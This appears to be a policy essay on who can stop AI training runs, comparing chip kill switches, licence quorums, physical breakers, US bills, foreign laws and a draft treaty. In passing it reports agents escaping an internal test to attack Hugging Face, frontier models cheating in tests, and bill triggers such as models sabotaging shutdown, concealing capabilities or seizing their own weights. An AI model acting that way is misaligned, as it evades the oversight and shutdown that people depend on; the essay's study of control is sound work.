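In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicion. If the United States required an off-switch, the suspicion would be correct for every later chip. Customers who could buy chips without one would do so, and the off-switch would no longer reach the buyers it was most likely to be used against.

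An off-switch would do more to deter buyers in countries that are free to choose between American and other suppliers than buyers in China, which may not be the main market at stake. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although sales of less advanced chips there still brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress is also preparing to block sales of the better chips to China for at least 18 months.

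Ansari considers the main objection political. If one state can disable chips everywhere, it has "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many other states will not accept. It would have this leverage even if it never used the power, because a government whose hospitals and banks ran on licensed chips would have to consider, in any trade dispute, whether its licenses would be renewed. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its member states and can't switch off anyone's reactor.

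American legislators have so far moved away from off-switches. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) to combat smuggling. As introduced, the bill required exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location. It also required the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have included disabling them.

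The House version dropped that idea. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the vote was 42 to 0 and that the bill did not force chipmakers to add remote disabling. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supported the bill, mentions a rule that the required mechanisms must not affect how the chips function.

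The fullest later text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. Under one clause, nothing in the measure directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This keeps the Act from being read as an order to install kill switches, but it doesn't prohibit a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, overstates the clause when it claims that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches.

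The Act is not yet law. The Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it to the final bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. The final wording was not yet public.

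Even then it would do little to stop a large training run. The June text exempts chips in the United States, where most of the largest sites are. For chips abroad, it provides for location checks, such as on-site audits or timing a signal's round trip to the chip. CAIS Action Fund says the timing method is accurate to about 50 miles. The Commerce Department might learn from these checks that a cluster had moved, and could ask the host country to send somebody to cut the power at the breakers, but the department would have no way to stop the chips itself.

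Nvidia's resistance to tracking has weakened under political pressure. An industry group it belongs to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of Eastland's report, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. Its objection to kill switches may be firmer, because a kill switch, unlike tracking, can stop a customer from using the chip.

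### Twenty local switches or one key

Suppose 20 sites each have a physical stop switch, and compare these switches with a single key that controls the chips at all 20. Each switch has a 1% chance per year of wrongful use, and so does the key. When a stop is justified, the key works 95% of the time, and so does each switch, independently of the others. These figures are only for illustration.

| | 20 local switches | One key |
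|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites wrongly stopped per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 sites stop wrongly at once | Practically zero | 1% |
| Average number of sites that stop when they should | 19 | 19 |
| Chance that all 20 stop when they should | 36% | 95% |
| Chance that none stops when it should | Practically zero | 5% |

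On average, both arrangements wrongly stop 0.2 sites a year and correctly stop 19 of 20. The key fails much less often than local switches do, but each failure affects every site instead of a few.

Wrongful stops usually do less harm when they affect one site at a time. If one site goes down, customers can move urgent work to the other 19, but if all 20 go down together, they have nowhere to move it, and several grids may lose large loads at once. If the harm grows with the square of the number of sites that stop together, the key's expected harm over a year is 0.01 × 20², or 4 units. The local switches' expected harm is 20 × 0.01 × 1², or 0.2 units, so the key is 20 times as harmful. If the harm adds up site by site instead, the key is no worse than the switches.

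How much a failed stop matters depends on why the sites have to stop. If a government wants to reduce the total amount of training, stopping 19 of 20 sites achieves nearly all of the reduction. If the remaining site has a full copy of a dangerous model, or agents there are attacking outside computers, even one failure may be unacceptable, and a 36% chance of stopping all 20 is poor. The local arrangement can improve that chance without a global key. If each site has a second way to stop that works 95% of the time and fails independently of the first, the site's own success rate rises to 99.75%. All 20 then stop in 95% of attempts, the same as with the key.

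The calculation depends heavily on the switches being independent. If one office gives the orders for all 20, they behave more like the key, except that 20 people each have a chance to notice a false order. The key is also less uniform than it appears in the table. If it works through licences with different expiry dates, some sites will stop days before others.

### Splitting the key

A valid licence can require cryptographic signatures from several parties, for example three of five governments, so no single party has to hold the whole key. Petrie recommends such a quorum to guard against theft, since a thief would have to steal three keys instead of one. The quorum also reduces any single state's leverage.

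If chips need a signed licence to keep running, they stop when too few parties sign. Requiring more signatures therefore makes the chips easier to stop, whereas requiring more signatures on a stop command makes them harder to stop. If negotiators required unanimity to prevent abuse and the system used licences, any one government could stop every chip by refusing to sign.

Suppose five governments have the same error rates as before. Each has a 1% chance per year of wrongly refusing to sign, and refuses in 95% of the cases where it should.

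| Signatures a licence needs | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance that a justified stop succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | One | 4.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five | Three | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| Any one | Five | Practically zero | 77% |

A single holder would have a 1% chance of a wrongful stop and a 95% chance of success, so a majority rule is much better on both measures. But this again assumes that the governments decide independently, which they do not. If three of the five are close allies and always decide together, those three alone determine whether the chips stop, and the chances return to the single holder's 1% and 95%.

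A government may also fail to answer because of a cyberattack, an election or an unrelated dispute, and the chips can't distinguish its silence from a refusal. Ansari lists this among the open questions, along with who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys and how much delay the signatures would add. The mathematics of split keys is well established, but Ansari found no prototype that applies it to AI training runs.

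### Pairing licences with local switches

Chip licences and physical stops have different weaknesses, so an operator could use both. If either one is enough to stop a site, all 20 sites in the example stop in about 97% of justified attempts, only slightly more than the 95% with the key alone. The larger gain comes when the key fails, because an average of 19 sites would still stop instead of none. However, wrongful stops would also rise, from 0.2 sites a year to about 0.4.

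Petrie's design would suit a closer combination with a local switch, because the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip powers on. A technician who opens the breakers stops the chips at once, without waiting for a licence to expire. If somebody later restores the power, the chips still can't compute until the authoriser issues new licences, so site staff can't restart them on their own.

The same feature would be a nuisance in ordinary operation. After a power failure, a site would need a billion fresh licences before training could resume. If the site had also lost its outside connection, couriers would have to carry the nonces out and the licences back. Individual servers that restarted after a fault would also need new licences. An operator could reduce the disruption by keeping spare servers powered and licensed.

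If local switches handled emergencies, the licences could last longer. A 30-day licence is useless against an attack in progress, but if an authoriser refused renewals for political reasons, the host state would have up to a month to object, negotiate or go to court before the last chips stopped. This would weaken the leverage that worries Ansari but not remove it, because the host would still depend on the next renewal.

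Longer licences make the arrangement worse when a cluster is causing immediate harm and the host state protects it. Nobody will open the breakers, and the chips may keep working for weeks. Shortening the licences again would help, but every other host would then have to accept that an outside authority could stop its chips within hours.

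## Who may order a stop under present laws and bills

Breakers and chip licences provide the means to stop a training run, but using them against the owner's wishes also takes legal authority. That authority consists of four powers, which a law can give to different people:

1. to order the stop
2. to work the device that carries it out
3. to veto the stop, either beforehand or by having it overturned
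4. to permit a restart

A minister might order a stop, a technician might open the breakers, a judge might overturn the order a week later, and a regulator might have to approve the restart. If the law covers only the minister's order, the technician can't be sure whether to obey it, and the developer can restart the run as soon as the officials leave.

Perez divides the subject into four dimensions. Technical affordances cover what people can interrupt, how quickly and with what side effects. Interruption authority is who may stop what, and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop, and epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts in judging it. Interruption authority, as he defines it, combines powers that usually belong to different organisations at a training cluster, so it helps to separate them. His questions about evidence matter just as much,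 because if an official may order a stop when danger is imminent but only the developer's engineers can interpret the logs, the developer largely decides whether the official learns of the danger.

### The laws and bills

Two U.S. House bills of 23 July 2026 would each let a cabinet member order an AI company to stop. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would also require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would allow emergency orders suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

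Neither bill is law. In late November, the Kill Switch Act was with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. The bill-tracking site LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, but its text was still unavailable a week later.

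Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers from January and may get some Republican support, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but President Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain, according to its review *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

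Other places already have relevant laws, though most of them have a different purpose:

- **European Union.** Article 14 of the AI Act requires a means of interrupting high-risk AI systems. It is law, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which will not apply before December 2027.
- **South Korea.** Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, in force since 2020, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of AI technologies and services.
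- **Texas.** Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, lets the grid operator have large electricity users curtailed in an emergency.
- **United Kingdom.** The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would let a minister give data-centre operators directions on national security grounds.

The first table compares who has the four powers.

| Instrument | Orders the stop | Works the device | Can veto or overturn it | Permits a restart |
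|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | The AI company | The Secretary, on petition, or a federal appeals court | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | The developer | The Secretary, after a hearing, or a federal court once the order is final | The Secretary, unless the order lapses first |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system for its user | The same person | Not specified | Not specified |
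| Korea, Article 60 | Head of a central government agency, by request | The developer, user or provider | The recipient, with a legitimate reason | Not specified |
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | The grid operator | The local utility, or the customer | Not specified | The grid operator, after the emergency |
| UK bill, as introduced | Secretary of State | The data-centre operator | A court, on judicial review | The Secretary of State |

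The second table compares what each instrument covers.

| Instrument | What may be stopped | Trigger | Duration | Is the site reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A model's output, users' access or the whole system | A serious incident that has already happened | No limit | For inspection only |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill) | Development, deployment or internal use | An imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 at a time | Possibly, if the site operator takes part in the run |
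| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system in use | The overseer's judgement | Not specified | No |
| Korea, Article 60 | An AI technology or service | Urgent danger to life or health | Not specified | Not as such |
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | The site's use of grid power | A shortage of electricity | Until the shortage ends | Yes |
| UK bill, as introduced | Systems at a data centre | A cyber threat to national security | Until the minister lifts it | Yes |

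### Whether the American bills reach a training run

The Kill Switch Act requires a company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The list does not mention training. An order "may include" these actions, so the Secretary could argue that it may also include others, but a court would have to accept that argument.

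The definitions may also exclude models still in training. The Act covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier cost example, at $300,000 an hour, would take 333 hours, or about two weeks, to reach that sum, and until then a new training run could be outside the Act. The company must also offer the technology to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a model still in training has earned nothing. Broadband Breakfast takes the Act to cover only systems offered to third parties. The text is unclear, and on a broader reading, a company that qualifies through its existing products would also be answerable for its unreleased models.

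The FRONTIER Act more plausibly covers training because its orders can suspend "development". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, reads the power as covering training. But the bill never defines the word, and two of its other provisions list development and training as separate items. A developer's lawyers could therefore argue that Congress meant different things by the two words. That argument is weak because the same section extends an order to models "developed" later by training on a suspended model's outputs. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that defines the term.

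The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest Llama 3 model, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵, would fall below that threshold. If each chip in the 100,000-chip cluster performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the cluster needs 29 days to cross the threshold. The Secretary might therefore have no frontier model to make an order about during the first four weeks of such a run, however worrying the early results were. But the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has merely "initiated" such training, which suggests that its drafters wanted to cover unfinished runs.

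### What has to happen before an order

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of four events would count:

- An AI system, or anyone else, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
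- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (parameters).

The triggers for concealment and unintended goals require no injury or damage, so they could be met often. According to Perez, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat. The Act excludes behavior in tests, but models that cheat in tests probably also conceal things in ordinary use. The main restraint is that the ordered action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

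The FRONTIER Act sets a higher threshold for harm, but the harm need not have happened yet. The Secretary of Commerce must find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The risk qualifies only if the model would contribute by helping with cyber weapons or weapons that can cause mass casualties, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

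The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of both bills. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* presents the Kill Switch Act as a response to the attack, but the sponsor's copy of the bill has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in it. That may be why the text fits the case badly. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that they were still in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

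Under the FRONTIER Act the test would not matter, because orders can cover internal use. But it would be difficult to show that an attack on a software platform threatened a billion dollars in damage or dozens of serious injuries. Even an official who knew everything on the day of the attack might have hesitated to use either power.

The FRONTIER Act tries to get officials more evidence by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed outside auditor. If the auditor determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. This gives someone other than the developer a say in judging the danger, which is what Perez means by epistemic standing. Three days is acceptable when a model is gradually becoming more capable during training, but if agents are already attacking outside computers, the developer will have to act before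 any official does.

### How long an order lasts and who can end it

A FRONTIER Act order begins as a provisional order, for which the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can dispense with both if the danger is too close. The order then follows a timetable:

1. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.
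2. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing.
3. The Secretary has 30 days from the application to hold the hearing and decide.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
5. If the Secretary has issued a final order in the meantime, it lasts 90 days. Each renewal, for up to another 90 days, requires a fresh finding based on the facts at the time.

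This leaves the government little room for delay. If the developer applies on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order. If the department misses that deadline, the developer may resume, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order without materially different facts. The Secretary must also justify the order at the hearing, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office emphasises. The developer does not have to prove that the model is safe.

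The developer has little recourse during the first 45 days, though. Before a final order is issued, a court may review the provisional order only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. An official appointed by the Secretary could conduct the only hearing. Leaving the 100,000-chip cluster idle for 45 days would cost $324 million. The federal district court in Washington can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

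Under the Kill Switch Act, an order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order and names nobody who must approve a restart, although the Secretary could presumably withdraw the order.

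If officials do nothing, a stop continues under the Kill Switch Act but eventually expires under the FRONTIER Act. An expiry date protects developers from a government that leaves an order in place for convenience. It works less well when a model is still dangerous, because training can resume after a missed deadline without anyone deciding that it is safe. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring each order to state the conditions for lifting it, so both sides know what they are working towards.

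### Who carries out the order

Both bills leave the company in control of the device. The Kill Switch Act would not give the Department of Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency notes, and it would not create a government-controlled switch. This avoids giving an intruder a central target, but the company can in practice veto a stop order, because nothing stops until its staff act.

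Penalties are meant to make that veto expensive. Defying an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily AI revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from AI, the minimum for coverage. For a company that earns $50 billion, it is about 15% of a day's AI revenue, which management might accept if it thought a rival would overtake it during the stop. The government must also give notice and offer a hearing before imposing the fine. The Attorney General could ask a court to compel the company, but that takes time as well.

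Another clause weakens the duty to have a working switch. A company is not in violation if the cause is a technical defect that it corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a flaw found in a routine test, but it could also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed when the government ordered a stop, as long as the company fixed it within the 30 days. Regular tests, which the bill does not expressly require, would protect better against a failed stop than the fine.

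The bill doesn't require a physical stop either. A company could probably meet the listed requirements with software similar to OpenAI's Control Room and its customer-facing shutdown tools. The Secretary would have 90 days to make binding rules on shutdown capability but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for it. Companies might therefore have to build the mechanism before they see the voluntary standards.

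The Kill Switch Act is more thorough about what happens after a stop. The company must preserve the model's weights and operational records, tell users as far as practicable how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through audits, data from the system, on-site inspections or other forensic methods. Inspectors could look at the breakers but would have no authority to open them. Preserving the weights keeps evidence available, but it would also let the developer resume from a checkpoint if the order ended.

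The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent inspection system and relies more on deterrence. Civil penalties reach $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order, or induces someone else to do so, risks up to ten years in prison. These penalties could matter during a stop, because a technician would have a strong reason to refuse a manager's request to restore power, and the manager would have a strong reason not to make it.

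The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar any federal official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly refers to section 8. The Commerce Department could no longer use export-control law on that ground, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026. The Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to section 8, so if Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company could argue that a Homeland Security order against it was unenforceable. The government would answer that the order rested on an incident that had already happened, and the courts would have to resolve the dispute during the emergency.

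### Europe and Korea

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers people who supervise an AI system in use, such as staff who review the output of a system that screens job applicants. They must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build this in, and the organisation using the system assigns someone to operate it. A separate article requires that organisation to suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk. Perez objects that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume.

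Training runs fall outside this scheme because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, and Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission can also have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but that power too concerns models on the market. A developer barred from selling a model in Europe could therefore still train its successor in a European data centre.

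Korea's provision is broader because it covers developers of AI technology as well as those who use it or provide services with it. The head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent urgent harm to a person's life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has a legitimate reason not to. The recipient judges, at least at first, whether its reason is legitimate, so a developer that disputed the danger might keep a training run going while the disagreement continued. As in Europe, the provision does not specify who permits a restart.

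### Perez's survey and his study of incidents

These gaps are typical. Only seven of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey, which covers the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, contain binding requirements about stopping. According to his October 2026 draft, no American instrument written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The president's executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI recognises the risks of frontier models and agents, but it doesn't settle who may order a halt, and it states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

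The number seven depends on which instruments Perez counted and on what he treated as binding. A survey of AI instruments also tends to miss general laws that a government could use to stop a cluster, such as those on electricity, fire safety or national security. The count is therefore better evidence of how little lawmakers have written about stopping AI than of what a determined government could do.

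Perez also examined what happens when AI systems cause harm, using some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He had two language models from different laboratories code each case independently under a protocol fixed in advance. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept involved no stop.

Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, what was missing depended on the type of harm. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could usually intervene but had no clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or autonomously, the means of stopping them was mostly missing. More autonomous systems were also stopped more often. Perez sees this as an early sign of the problem with AI agents, but it may also be that a crashed vehicle is easier to notice than a biased score.

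Fixing the protocol in advance made it harder to adjust the categories to suit the results, and using two models reduced the influence of either one's quirks. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two well-informed people. The database is also a skewed sample. A danger that somebody stops in time often causes no harm and never becomes an incident, and a report written on the day of the harm may not mention a later stop. Both effects would make stops look rarer than they are, while the absence of minor harms that nobody stopped or reported would make them look more common.

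The 80% figure has little bearing on training clusters, because most recorded incidents concern systems already in use. It is more useful for showing that the authority to order a stop can exist without the means to carry it out, and vice versa. A site with excellent breakers but no rule about who may order their use resembles the deepfake cases, while a country that passed the FRONTIER Act without requiring any shutdown mechanism could have the authority but not the means.

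### Powers over the site

Among the laws in force, Texas's Senate Bill 6 comes closest to a public power to disconnect a cluster. A customer that draws 75 MW or more and connects to the Texas grid after 31 December 2025 must be on a circuit that the utility can curtail when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to cut demand to prevent a wider failure. The utility must have the equipment in place before it connects the customer. ERCOT can also direct large customers to switch to their backup generators or reduce their load before a shortage becomes that severe.

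ERCOT could not lawfully use this power to stop a dangerous training run, because the power applies only during an electricity shortage. A stop made for another reason would be a wrongful stop even if the danger was real. The power would also be poorly suited to this, because it cuts only the grid supply, and the order to use backup power is given on the assumption that the computers will keep running. However, the law shows that a legislature can require a disconnection device as a condition of connecting to the grid, and that data-centre developers will still build in its jurisdiction.

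The UK bill as introduced would cover training sites on grounds closer to AI safety. It would put data centres of 1 MW or more under the country's cyber security rules, or 10 MW or more if a company runs them only for itself. If a cyber threat endangered national security, the Secretary of State could direct an operator to take steps such as isolating high-risk systems. If AI agents in a British cluster were attacking outside computers, this could amount to a hard stop of the cluster's network connections. It would be much harder to describe a training run as a cyber threat if the only danger came from what the model was learning.

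Senate Bill 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included the training of a model. It would also have required the operator of a large computing cluster to be able to promptly shut down the resources that a customer was using to train or run models. The operator would have had the device and a legal duty to maintain it. The bill did not give an official the power to order its use in an emergency, so the decision would have remained with the companies, apart from court action.

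The American bills of 2026 mostly reverse this arrangement. They let an official order a stop, but the order goes to the AI company. Under the Kill Switch Act, a landlord or site operator that does not offer an AI system has no duty to act. If the developer refused to stop, the Secretary could not require the landlord's technicians to carry out the stop instead.

The FRONTIER Act goes somewhat further, because its orders also bind anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation with" the developer in the suspended activity. The wording resembles the federal courts' rule on who must obey an injunction. A cloud company that kept supplying chips to a suspended run after receiving a copy of the order would probably be bound. It is less certain that a landlord supplying only power and cooling would be. Even if the landlord were bound, it would have to stop taking part,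 and it could try to do so without opening the breakers.

American states could fill part of this gap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that states may move faster than Congress on AI. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would prevent states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. A duty to maintain a physical stop is not on that list, and a state could place it on site operators, who are not developers under the bill. Courts might still find that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme, especially if a state official ordered a stop that the Secretary of Commerce had declined to order.

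For now, the EU's rules, Korea's law and the two American bills are aimed mainly at companies that develop, offer or use AI. Texas's law regulates the electricity connection, and the UK bill would regulate the data-centre operator, but neither was written to stop a training run. Perez proposes a public emergency authority to order interruptions at the infrastructure level, including at data centres. Without such an authority, an American official would probably need a court order to make a landlord's staff open the breakers over the developer's objection.

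## The case for host-state operators

An American court order would be of little use if the breakers were in Abu Dhabi. The technicians there have to obey the law of the United Arab Emirates, and so do the police who could make them act. The argument for host-state operators starts from this fact. It concludes that a public body of the host state, or a site operator under that state's law, should hold the physical stop. It has five premises:

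1. Somebody at the site has to work a physical stop.
2. Only the host state can lawfully compel people at the site and enter the premises.
3. States will not install a stop that a foreign power can trigger.
4. The host bears the local consequences of a stop.
5. A host that misuses its stop can affect only its own territory.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction. Published sources partly support the premises about legal power and foreign triggers. The other three premises follow, more or less securely, from how clusters and grids work.

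### What supports each premise

A physical stop by definition needs somebody at the site, so the case for having someone there is only as strong as the case for keeping the last stop off the network. That need doesn't settle who the person should answer to, since a technician the developer flew in from California would also meet it.

The host's legal power rests on the territorial principle, which gives a state jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. According to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, governments commonly invoke this principle for such sites. But the state where the operating company has its headquarters and the states where its users live may also claim jurisdiction, so the review supports the host's authority without showing that it is exclusive. A government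 with a valid claim also does not necessarily control the site.

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The United States can fine an American company at home for what it does abroad, but it can't send marshals into a foreign switch room without the host state's consent, which a treaty can give in advance. Only the host state and those it has agreed to let in may therefore enforce a stop at the site.

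European officials openly dislike foreign triggers. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, presented measures in June 2026 that were partly meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. She was talking about critical systems in general, so her remark applies to a training cluster's breakers only by analogy. Ansari's objection to chip licences, that many states will not accept one state's power to disable chips everywhere, is more relevant. A state that badly wants advanced chips might still accept a foreign trigger to get them. States that have other suppliers or enough power to refuse are the least likely to accept one.

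The premise about local consequences is inferred from the effects on the grid and on other customers. If losing a gigawatt of demand destabilizes a small grid, the host's households and hospitals suffer first. This is a good reason to give the host a say in how a stop proceeds, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether to stop at all. The host may stop too rarely, because it bears most of the local harm from stopping but shares the danger of a continuing run with the rest of the world.

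The earlier comparison between 20 local switches and one key included the claim that misuse stays within the host's territory. A host's breakers can only cut power to equipment on its own soil, but the harm also reaches people elsewhere who depend on those chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states may gain leverage over American technological and economic decisions if much of the US AI industry comes to depend on foreign sites.

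The need for site staff and the host state's legal power are enough to show that the people beside the breakers, whoever employs them, must be able to carry out a lawful order from the host. The stronger conclusion, that these people should take orders from nobody else, is less well supported because it depends on the less secure claims about foreign triggers and misuse.

### The rival holders

Among the other possible holders, the developer has the best information. Its engineers can read the logs, and in most emergencies their soft stop will probably come first. But the developer also loses the most money from a stop, and OpenAI's responders let an evaluation continue in June 2026 when they could have ended it. A developer operating abroad may also occupy the site only under a contract. If it has a dispute with the landlord, or the host state seizes the building, its staff could lose access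 to the switch room while the chips keep running.

The home state has jurisdiction over the developer's executives, and both American bills would let a cabinet member order the company to stop. Such an order can work abroad, since an engineer in San Francisco can cancel a job in Abu Dhabi. But it doesn't help when remote commands have stopped working, which is the situation the physical stop is for. The home state would then have to ask the host state for help.

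An electricity utility is normally subject to the host's law, so giving it the stop mechanism would change which local staff operate it but not which state they answer to. The utility knows more about the grid than anyone at the site, but its breaker alone would not cut off the batteries and generators, so it would be more useful as a partner in planning the stop than as its operator.

If the danger concerns everyone, that is a reason for an international body to hold the stop mechanism, but it could station staff beside the breakers only with the host state's consent, and they would have to leave if the host withdrew it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA to oversee AI training. The agency and its member states would agree on limits to computation, which would then take legal force in each of those states, so enforcement would still depend on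 national law. The agency has a stronger claim to order a stop that concerns several states, and to check afterwards that the stop has happened, than to operate the breakers itself.

The developer, the home state and an international body therefore compete with the host mainly for the power to order a stop. A law can separate that power from the job of operating the device.

### A host that refuses, and the draft treaty

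A host that profits from a cluster may refuse to stop it. It is more likely to worry that a stop would frighten off investment, or to want the finished model for itself, than to worry about the direct loss. Leaving the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example idle for two weeks would cost about $100 million, mostly borne by the developer. If the host normally earned a tenth as much from taxes and electricity, it would lose $10 million. By comparison, Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to the Emirates between 2023 and 2029, according to Asia Society. The host may also be unprepared. Barnett and colleagues fear that governments may need an emergency before they take the danger seriously enough to consider restrictions, and by then it is late to start fitting locks and training staff.

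Outside verification is the usual answer to the concern that a host state might refuse to shut a site down. Inspectors can't force anyone to open a breaker, but they can report a refusal to other states, which can then respond with sanctions or, if the chips need licences, by withholding renewals.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations; the largest Llama 3 model used about 38 times that many. Each member state would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities that it declares to a Coalition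 Technical Body, where it would accept continuous on-site verification. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee the Technical Body and could veto its decisions.

Under Article VII, if the Technical Body finds that its methods cannot provide sufficient assurance that the hardware is not doing prohibited work, the hardware "must be powered off". In-person inspectors, or other mechanisms that the Technical Body approves, then continually verify that it stays off. The article does not specify who cuts the power.

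Under other articles, each member must prevent prohibited training by anyone within its jurisdiction, and must report and halt any run above the limit that it discovers. The commentary adds that large data centres may stay where they are, in private ownership. The most natural reading is that the host state is responsible for the power-off, the site operator's staff carry it out, and inspectors confirm it.

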